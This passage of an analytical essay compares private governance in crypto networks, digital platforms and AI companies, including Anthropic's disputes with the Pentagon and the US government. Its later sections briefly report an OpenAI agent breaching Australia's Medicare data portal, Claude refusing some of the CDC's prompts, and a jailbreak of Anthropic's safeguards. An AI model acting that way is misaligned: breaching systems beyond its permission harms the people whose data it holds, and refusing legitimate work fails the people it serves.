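Tornado Cash was harder to stop. It is a set of smart contracts that mixes many people's crypto so that payments are hard to trace. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. The contracts kept running because their creators had given up the ability to change them. But GitHub took down the code, Circle froze dollar stablecoins at the sanctioned addresses, and Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev.

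In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because contracts that nobody can control aren't anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. But a Dutch court had already sentenced Pertsev to more than five years in prison in May 2024, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on the more serious charges. Barlow had conceded in 1996 that governments would still rule people's bodies, and that power turned out to matter more than whether they could stop the code.

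Stablecoins are easier for states to reach because their issuers can freeze them. Circle has done so, and Tether, the largest issuer, had frozen more than $2 billion by 2025, much of it at the request of police. These freezes sometimes help victims of theft, but they also mean that a DAO holding stablecoins depends on a company that obeys governments.

In March 2023, the bank holding $3.3 billion of Circle's reserves failed, and Circle's stablecoin, USDC, fell as low as 87 cents. MakerDAO held about $3.1 billion of USDC at the time. Born and colleagues describe how its members passed emergency limits within 48 hours. This is good evidence against the claim that DAOs are always slow. But USDC recovered only after the US government promised to protect the bank's depositors.

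### What can the defenders point to?

Bitcoin has resisted powerful companies better than any DAO. In May 2017 more than 50 companies, backed by over 80 percent of the computing power that adds entries to the ledger, agreed to change bitcoin's rules so it could handle more payments. Many users refused to install the new software, and in November the companies gave up.

The companies failed because every user who runs the full bitcoin software checks each new entry and rejects any that breaks the rules, no matter how much computing power is behind it. A majority of miners can delay payments or reverse recent ones, but they can't force a new rule on anyone. The four questions about private sovereigns don't apply well to bitcoin because nobody can act alone.

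But useful changes are hard too. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 turn out to affect the signatures bitcoin uses, bitcoin's users will have to agree on a replacement, and nobody can order the owners of old coins to move them.

Forking protects minorities in a way that elections don't, because the losing side can leave with a copy of the system. The users who disliked Sun's takeover kept their balances, posts and most of their community on Hive. But a fork can't copy anything outside the ledger. When Ethereum changed how it adds entries in 2022, some miners kept a copy of the old system running, and Circle and Tether honored their stablecoins only on the new one. The copied stablecoins were worthless because the dollars backing them hadn't been copied.

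Lido pools people's ether to earn rewards and gives each depositor a tradable receipt. Depositors bear most of the risk, but holders of a separate token make the decisions. Since mid-2025, a system called dual governance has protected depositors by letting them lock up their receipts to protest a decision. Locking 1 percent of all receipts delays the decision by 5 to 45 days. If protesters lock 10 percent, the decision can't take effect until they have been able to withdraw their ether.

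Depositors still can't make rules, and small depositors need large allies to reach the 10 percent threshold, which was worth over $2 billion in 2025. But even if Binance used its tokens to force a decision through, depositors could leave before it applied to them.

### What carries over to AI?

Crypto's record suggests that giving users a vote might not be enough to control an AI developer. Most users probably wouldn't vote, and the company could suspend the votes, as Jupiter's team did. People who use a model through their employer might have no say, just as Binance's customers had none when it voted with their STEEM. Denis Smirnov of DAO Builders told ForkLog that he expects AI agents to prepare proposals and take over part of the work of running DAOs. That could help people who have no time to read proposals, but if thousands of them rely on the same model, its developer could sway all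 their votes.

States could act against a hosted AI service more easily than against Tornado Cash, because the service needs data centers, staff and a bank account. An open-weight model is more like Tornado Cash, because a government can't recall the copies but can prosecute the people who published them.

Forking carries over to AI least well. Hive's founders copied everything that mattered in less than three weeks and for little money, so anyone who took over Steem had to expect to lose its users. A frontier developer's customers can't copy its model, because the weights are secret. Even if they got a copy, they would need many chips to run it for everyone and far more to train a successor. Users of an open-weight model can fork only the version they already have.

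Lido's protection would also be weaker for AI users. A depositor who leaves Lido gets back ether, which is worth the same everywhere. The bookkeeper with forty clients could export her notes during a 45-day delay, but she would have to spend much of that time rebuilding her agents and permissions with another provider.

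## How did digital platforms come to govern their users?

Billions of people use Facebook, Amazon or an iPhone under rules that one company wrote and can rewrite, while few have ever voted in a DAO. Legal scholars call this private ordering, in which private bodies make rules and enforce them through contracts, code or control of access. Stock exchanges and sports leagues have long done this, but platforms govern far more people, often without a person reviewing the individual case.

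### How a platform makes a rule stick

A platform's rules start with its terms of service, a contract that most users accept without reading and can't negotiate. The terms typically let the company change the rules and close accounts, so a user who goes to court may find that she had already agreed to let the company do what she is suing over.

Platforms use software to make some acts impossible. In most countries, iPhone owners can't install ordinary apps from outside Apple's store. Ranking is less visible. A platform can leave a post up but show it to almost nobody, and the author may never find out. Control of payments works even against people who have their own websites. In December 2010, without a court order, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US diplomatic cables. As a last resort, a platform can remove an account, and the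 user can lose her audience, purchases and old messages. Hosted AI services use most of the same tools.

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig explained that law, social norms, prices and physical design constrain people in different ways. A driver can ignore a speed limit and risk a fine, but a speed bump slows him down even when no police are around. Software works like the speed bump, because nobody has to catch an offender and no judge considers whether a case deserves an exception. Lessig argued that the internet had no fixed nature and that whoever wrote the code would decide how free it was, whereas Barlow had assumed that it would stay free by its nature. Grimmelmann writes in *Anarchy, Status Updates, and Utopia* that "whoever controls the software makes the rules."

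### From gut feeling to rulebook

Kate Klonick's article "The New Governors" (2018) describes how platforms came to govern speech. An early Facebook employee told her that moderators removed a post if it made you "feel bad in your gut". That worked while the moderators were a few similar young graduates in California. By 2009 Facebook was also using teams in Hyderabad, and people with different backgrounds needed written rules to make the same decisions. The rules grew longer and more exact, and by 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported about 15,000 content reviewers. Klonick attributes the way platforms govern speech partly to commercial interest, since users leave a site full of abuse, and partly to the company lawyers' belief in American ideas about free speech.

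The state helped platforms gain power over their users. The 1996 telecommunications law that Barlow attacked included Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and what the sites take down. The Supreme Court later struck down the law's indecency rules but left Section 230 in place.

Vili Lehdonvirta, in *Cloud Empires* (2022), finds the same pattern in online markets. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, hoped that buyers and sellers would keep each other honest through public ratings. Fraud grew as the site filled with strangers, so eBay wrote rules, hired investigators and built a system that came to handle, by its own count, about 60 million disputes a year. Lehdonvirta argues that founders who wanted to escape the state rebuilt much of it, including contract enforcement and something like courts, without making themselves answerable to the people they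 governed.

In a 2017 essay about Amazon, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale used the term "functional sovereignty" to describe this kind of power. Such a company competes in a market while setting the terms on which everyone else may sell there, and it takes over functions of government one at a time. A merchant whom Amazon suspends appeals first to Amazon. But governments can sometimes take a function back. When New York City began enforcing its registration rules for short-term rentals in September 2023, most of Airbnb's short-term listings there disappeared.

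### Do the rules go away if the company does?

In *No Mods, No Masters*, Grimmelmann and Sobel argue that content moderation is how an online community settles its own disputes, and that the many people who blame the company or the government for rules they dislike are mostly mistaken. Members harass each other, post spam and argue about what belongs, and somebody has to decide. Once the community is large, only a bureaucracy with written procedures can decide so many cases. They compare the way communities keep developing such bureaucracies to the way unrelated sea creatures keep evolving into the shape of a crab. If they are right, the disputes will continue without the state or the moderator, and new rules will follow.

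The social network Parler promised to allow anything the US Constitution protects. In the summer of 2020, people who disliked the site flooded it with obscene and mocking posts, and Parler quickly began to remove them, although nearly all were legal. The technology writer Mike Masnick has followed similar changes at Gab, Gettr and Truth Social.

Parler, however, was still one company with one set of servers. Several networks now have no owner, and they are a harder test.

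Mastodon consists of thousands of servers that exchange posts, each with its own administrator and rules. In July 2019 Gab, which was popular with the far right, switched to Mastodon's software. Nobody could stop it, because the software is free for anyone to use. But the administrators of most other large servers blocked Gab, so Gab's users could talk to few people outside Gab. Administrators, who are often volunteers, also have power over the users of their own servers. They can delete an account or shut the server down, and users who move to another server can take their followers with them but not their old posts.

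Bluesky runs on a protocol that lets users move their accounts to another host and subscribe to moderation services that outsiders run. The company still moderates its own app, and in 2024 it received about 6.5 million reports from users. In April 2025 it hid dozens of accounts from users in Turkey at the government's request. People using other apps to read the same network could still see the accounts.

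Nostr goes furthest in limiting platforms' power over users. A user's identity is a cryptographic key, and she sends her posts to any servers willing to carry them, so nobody can delete her account. The servers still refuse spam, and some charge for entry. If a thief copies her key, nobody can give her a new one and make everyone else accept it.

Rules appeared on all three networks, as Grimmelmann and Sobel would expect. Their claim about bureaucracy holds up less well, because one sensible person can manage a Mastodon server with a few hundred members. The networks' small size may also matter. Mastodon has roughly a million active users a month, while Facebook has about three billion. Decentralization did change who had the final say. A person banned from one Mastodon server can join another that afternoon and write to most of the same people.

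### Apple and Epic

Epic Games sold virtual goods in its iPhone game Fortnite, and Apple took 30 percent of each sale. On August 13, 2020, Epic added its own cheaper checkout. Apple removed Fortnite from its store within hours, and Epic sued.

Epic lost most of the case because the courts found that Apple's business model didn't violate antitrust law. They also found that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by limiting what developers could tell customers about cheaper ways to pay, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal (Fortune, 2024). Apple therefore had to allow links to outside checkouts under a 2021 order from Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

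Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of 12 or 27 percent on purchases made through them. On a $10 purchase, 27 percent is $2.70. A card processor takes perhaps another 30 cents, so the developer pays the same $3 that Apple had charged before. Few developers used the links, according to MacRumors (2026).

In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt of court and forbade it to charge any fee on the links in the US. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). But the court thought a total ban on fees went too far. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that Apple may recover only the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links. Apple has since proposed commissions of 5 to 15 percent, and Wilts (2026) reports in *Epic Games presses Apple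 on 'linked-out' fees* that Epic seemed ready to fight them.

Apple also went back to the Supreme Court, which agreed in June 2026 to decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, expects a ruling in 2027 and says Apple is collecting nothing on US links in the meantime. In November, 32 states and the District of Columbia sided with Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

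Apple had to obey somebody, unlike the people who fought over Steem. But Fortnite was missing from the US App Store for almost five years, and Epic could afford to wait because it earned most of its money elsewhere. A small developer would probably have paid the 30 percent commission, even with a good case. Google fared worse than Apple in a separate case. A jury found that it had monopolized app distribution on Android phones, even though those phones had always allowed apps from other sources.

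### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta built its own check. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced a panel of outside experts that would review the company's decisions about posts, and it took its first cases in 2020. The Oversight Board (2023) publishes the charter that sets out its powers:

| Question | Answer in the charter |
| --- | --- |
| Can it order Meta to restore or remove a post? | Yes, unless that could break the law |
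| Must Meta treat identical posts the same way? | Only if Meta finds this feasible |
| Can it change Meta's rules? | No, it can only recommend changes |
| Who pays for it? | A trust that Meta funds, with trustees whom Meta appoints |
| Who can change the charter? | The trustees and the Board, but only if Meta agrees |

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's orders but can reject its recommendations. In a September 2026 case, the Board ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. It also made nine recommendations, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026). Meta has to respond to those within 60 days.

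Meta has carried out 75 percent of the Oversight Board's more than 300 recommendations, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years. One recommendation concerned an Iranian protest slogan that can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". Meta agreed to stop treating the slogan as a threat, and posts with it rose by 29 percent on the Instagram accounts that the Board tracked.

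The Board's financial independence from Meta is real but temporary. Meta can't take back the money it has paid into the trust, but it decides whether to pay in more. It has promised at least $370 million since 2019. In 2026 it extended the funding through 2028 with what Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* calls a "top-up". MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, puts the amount at $13 million.

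The Board also decides very few cases. When Meta renewed the Board's funding in 2022, the Board had received more than a million appeals and decided 25 cases. It didn't review permanent bans until 2026. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes the first such review. Meta, not the banned user, brought the case. The Board upheld the ban but criticized Meta's unclear rules and slow procedures.

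Meta can also leave the Board out of large decisions. In 2022 it asked the Board for advice on how to handle posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request weeks later, citing the danger to its staff. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* points out that the danger had existed all along. In January 2025 Meta dropped its US fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hate speech. "We did not know that they were going to be revising that standard," said the Board's co-chair, Michael McConnell (Hetzner, 2025, *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision to relax hate speech*). Three months later the Board complained that Meta had acted "hastily" (BusinessWorld, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*), but Meta kept the new policy.

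Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the Board with meaningful reforms and more independence than skeptics expected. But she finds that it often avoids the hardest questions and that, as Aytac worried, its decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine had no judge or board to turn to over Starlink. A government minister had used Twitter to ask Musk for the service in the first days of the invasion, and the army came to rely on it to fly drones and direct artillery.

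Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea and the cutoff during a Ukrainian counteroffensive seem to have been separate events, both in the autumn of 2022. Musk later said of Crimea that he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage there, then corrected himself. According to a Reuters investigation in July 2025, Musk ordered engineers to make the cutoff, which was around Kherson. It disconnected at least a hundred terminals, and troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

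In June 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which was the closest thing to a check on Musk's control of the service. A paying customer can insist on terms, but this customer was the US government, so Ukraine now depended on Washington as well as on Musk. Ukraine also couldn't easily switch to another provider. In the spring of 2025 it had roughly 50,000 Starlink terminals, while the main European alternative, Eutelsat, had fewer than a thousand there.

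Musk's control has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX limited service in the country to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. Ukraine's defense ministry had asked for this but could not have forced the company to do it.

### What Europe's two laws changed

The European Union (EU) has gone further than the United States in regulating such decisions by law. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) mostly makes it easier to leave or bypass a platform, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly makes it easier to contest its decisions.

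The DMA has applied since March 2024 to a handful of "gatekeepers", including Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta. It requires Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU. That same March, Apple closed the account that Epic needed to build one, but reversed itself within days after the European Commission, which enforces the law, asked for an explanation. Epic opened its store in August 2024. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about outside offers, and fined Meta €200 million over its use of personal data. European users now have more choice, but Apple has responded to the law by charging developers new fees and withholding or delaying some features in Europe.

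Under the DSA, a platform that removes a post or closes an account must tell the user why. All but the smallest platforms must also let users appeal, first to the company and then to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. That body's decision doesn't bind the platform. The largest platforms must assess the risks they create and pay for audits, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide revenue. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, Musk's social network, for misleading checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

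Monteiro (2026) objects that duties of this kind cover how a platform governs but not who governs, so they leave its rule unchallenged. A user in Lisbon can now learn why Facebook removed her post, but she still has no part in writing the rule Facebook applied.

### Are private rules better than law?

*A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers* (Inserra, 2024) makes the libertarian case for leaving platforms alone. It grants that platforms may be biased, but argues that their rules express their private owners' preferences and that governments will only make the problems worse. Defenders of private ordering usually add that private rules are faster than law, more varied and easier to leave.

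They are often right about speed. No court system could settle 60 million disputes over late parcels in a year. But fast decisions also produce many mistakes. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that the Oversight Board criticized Meta in October 2026 for removing posts connected with the anti-Trump "No Kings" protests and with Brazil's election, and that Meta blamed technical glitches. Platforms can also be slow in urgent cases. In the Board's first case about a banned account, the user had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board found that Meta didn't review these threats promptly, and the review that led to the ban began only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew.

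Reddit is the best evidence for variety in platform governance. Volunteers run its thousands of communities under their own rules, and *The Federalists of the Internet?* compares the arrangement to American federalism. But Reddit can remove a community's moderators, a power the federal government lacks over state governors. When thousands of communities closed in June 2023 to protest new charges for third-party apps, the company threatened to replace moderators who wouldn't reopen them. Monteiro wants to make this division of power harder to revoke. Users would bargain collectively with the platform over which rules communities get to set, and the company's legal protection would depend on such a deal.

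Governments sometimes shape companies' private rules, too. Jack Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) argues that governments now often control speakers by pressuring the companies that carry their speech. Bluesky's hiding of accounts in Turkey fits this description. McConnell, speaking for himself, said that Meta's changes in January 2025 looked like "buckling to political pressure" from the incoming Trump administration.

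The strongest part of the defense is that users can leave, and this holds for any single app that has good rivals. But apps depend on other companies. Many users moved to Parler because they disliked the rules at Facebook and Twitter. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler from their stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, within about two days, because they thought it did too little about violent posts. The site was offline for about a month. Apple let the app back into its store that spring, after Parler agreed to moderate more.

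## What happens when AI companies and governments clash or combine?

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, so governments and AI developers may each have something the other needs. The clearest test so far of how much each side needs the other is the dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

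### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

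In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law doesn't account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

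Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

The formal designation is dated March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified it, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

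Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit), three judges |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and both bans | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
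| Latest | Still in effect on September 25 | October 13: Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. By then, the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that once Anthropic delivers a model to the military, the company can't change it, shut it down or see how the military uses it. She rejected only some lesser claims.

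On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." Michael replied the next day that the company was still a designated risk, as Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Michael was right, because Lin's ruling didn't cover the designation under the second law.

In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, its majority upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.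 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Lin's finding that Anthropic has no off switch and Katsas's worry about shutdowns can both be correct, because a model trained to refuse some requests can do so without any action by its developer. For example, in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. The Pentagon tests models before it uses them, but tests can miss a refusal that only an unusual situation would trigger. Any developer's model might refuse a task in combat, so this risk is a better argument for testing all of them than for blacklisting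 one.

The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts but can't stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, and Trump's government-wide ban is blocked.

### A check on power, or an unelected veto?

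Anthropic's supporters see a company that stood up to the state and paid for it. They are a varied group. The libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google all supported it in court. Mass surveillance used to need thousands of human readers, and some of them might refuse or talk to a newspaper. If software does the reading, its supplier may be among the few left who can refuse. (The same is true of coups, which have also needed many people's cooperation.)

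But Anthropic's two bans were a weak check on state power. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no way to see whether the Pentagon obeyed it. The surveillance ban protected only Americans. Anthropic could also have dropped both bans at any time, as it had agreed to drop most of the others. Civic republicans would say Americans who relied on the bans depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

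Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A calmer version of his argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses weapons, but nobody elected Amodei. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a ban. That would put a private executive in the position Musk was in when he cut off Starlink around Kherson. Amodei answered that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role beyond its usage rules.

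A supplier that turns down a customer isn't ruling that customer if the customer can go elsewhere. Ukraine's army had no real substitute for Starlink, which is a large difference from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

The answer would change if every frontier developer kept the same two bans, because together they could veto military policy. That would be true even if many people thought the policy they blocked was terrible. Congress could take the decision away from both sides by passing a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until it does, a cabinet secretary and a few executives will decide the question in each new contract.

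According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic's main worry about the September ruling is that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. As Lin said, the Pentagon is free to buy from someone else. Hegseth's order went much further by telling other companies whom they could deal with. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation and what it meant to be associated with the company.

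### How hard was it for the government to leave?

The government's attempt to stop using Claude gives some idea of how much it depends on its AI suppliers. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week, but the military gave itself 180 days. A targeting or intelligence system built around one model takes months to rebuild and test. A month after the order, Claude was still "deeply embedded" in military systems, and the Pentagon was using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

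Some agencies returned to Anthropic for a better model. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. Lin's order cites news reports that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos that month, while government lawyers were defending the supply-chain label in court.

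### Twenty days without Fable

In June the government showed it could do more than refuse to buy. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of the safeguards.

Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, then warned officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the safeguards. On June 12 the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic didn't do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter imposing export controls. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

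The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. When Amodei called Lutnick to say the order would have this effect, Lutnick replied that it was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any trick. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter. But a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and that the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had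 judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic may therefore have been too confident.

The government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It then lifted the controls, and the models returned on July 1. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release. OpenAI was not part of the dispute, but its next model, GPT-5.6, was also on hold while the company had daily technical talks with officials.

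Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court for months but obeyed a Commerce Department order in less than five hours. One reason is that a government can control a hosted model through a single company but can't recall copies of an open-weight one. Anthropic said the models had reached hundreds of millions of people. None of them got a hearing, and those outside the United States couldn't vote against the officials who gave the order.

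### Models by application, and a late warning from OpenAI

Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic has a good reason to restrict access to Mythos, because a tool that finds flaws in a hospital's software helps whoever uses it first, and it's better if that is the hospital. But the restriction makes Anthropic something like a licensing authority, without the formal process that Utah must follow to take away a doctor's license. A small hospital that Anthropic turned down could still use Fable or a rival's model, so it would lose only the advantage Mythos has over those. That loss is probably bearable for now,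 but it would matter much more if attackers had a model as strong as Mythos and the hospital didn't.

In June the US government also helped decide who got access. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, and in early July it was unclear when allied countries would have it. A Danish bank that wants the strongest defensive model may therefore need approval from a foreign company and, in a crisis, from a foreign government.

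Australia faced a different kind of dependence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government wasn't told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

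The delay matters even if the agent did little harm, because officials can't investigate a breach or close the hole that allowed it if they don't know it happened. Laws on data breaches mostly place duties on the organization that was holding the data. They weren't written for an intruder that is a well-known company and could simply have phoned. Compare the encryption weaknesses of December 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government promptly and before telling the public. These were very different events, so one shouldn't read too much into the contrast, but a developer has obvious reasons to keep Washington better informed than Canberra. (Outside evaluators might catch some incidents sooner.)

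Switching providers wouldn't have protected Australia either. A government can cancel its own contracts with OpenAI, but an agent working for somebody else can still visit its website.

### Do technology oligarchs want a weak state?

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in "Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia" (2025) that the richest technology owners need a strong state, whatever they say about freedom from government, and try to reshape it to suit themselves. She defines oligarchy as the use of extreme wealth to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. She attributes technology oligarchs' power partly to clever use of corporate law and partly to owning infrastructure that everyone else relies on.

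Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta although he owns only around an eighth of the company. They give him that control because courts enforce corporate charters. Patents, trade secrets and contracts with cloud customers also depend on courts. An oligarch who abolished the state would have to hire his own judges and guards, and would then face the problem Nozick described among competing protection agencies, where protection from the second strongest agency has little value.

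Elon Musk fits the rest of Cohen's thesis. In 2025 he ran a White House effort to cut federal agencies while his companies held billions of dollars in federal contracts. That June he quarreled with Trump, who threatened to cancel the contracts. Musk then threatened to retire the spacecraft that NASA uses to send astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded they couldn't do without most of them.

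Cohen's account of corporate control fits the leading AI developers less well. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the company's board, and under a 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Such arrangements can fail. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors brought him back within five days. But Altman and Amodei depend on their employees and investors more than Zuckerberg does on his.

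The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, says AI companies and the state are fusing. In *Artificial Power* (2025), it argues that talk of a race with China lets AI companies present their interests as the nation's, which helps them get public support and avoid regulation. Many events in 2025 support the claim that companies and the state are fusing. In January, OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data center plan at the White House. In June, the US Army made four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, lieutenant colonels in the reserve. In August, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

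Anthropic's bitter dispute with the Pentagon looks like evidence against fusion, but someone who believes in fusion can answer that the state rewards companies that cooperate, as OpenAI did, and makes an example of those that don't. The thesis doesn't predict much if both cooperation and conflict confirm it.

A better test of the merger is whether the government ever seriously harms a company that is trying to cooperate. It did so in June when it kept GPT-5.6 on hold. This suggests that the merger is incomplete and that the government had more power than the companies, at least that month. Amazon's part in the shutdown fits Cohen's thesis better. Its call to a cabinet secretary started the process that took Anthropic's best product off the market, though Amazon owned part of Anthropic and may simply have been worried.

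### Is the state still stronger?

People who think so, like Walt and Drezner on technology companies generally, can point to four things that governments control.

Anthropic's best protection against the government was the courts, which are themselves part of the state. Lin could block a presidential order, and the government obeyed at least enough that Michael had to rely on the second designation. A company with no court to go to would have had to give in or leave the country.

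**Contracts.** The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, about 0.02 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026. Losing that money alone would hardly have hurt Anthropic, but the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 because so many of its other customers also sell to the government. Contracts also make the government dependent on companies, as the SpaceX review showed.

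Governments have leverage over AI companies because a company can't hide a data center and needs permits and enormous amounts of power to run one. They have been slow to use it. Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center for about a year before the county gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Local officials who want the investment and tax revenue are reluctant to shut data centers down.

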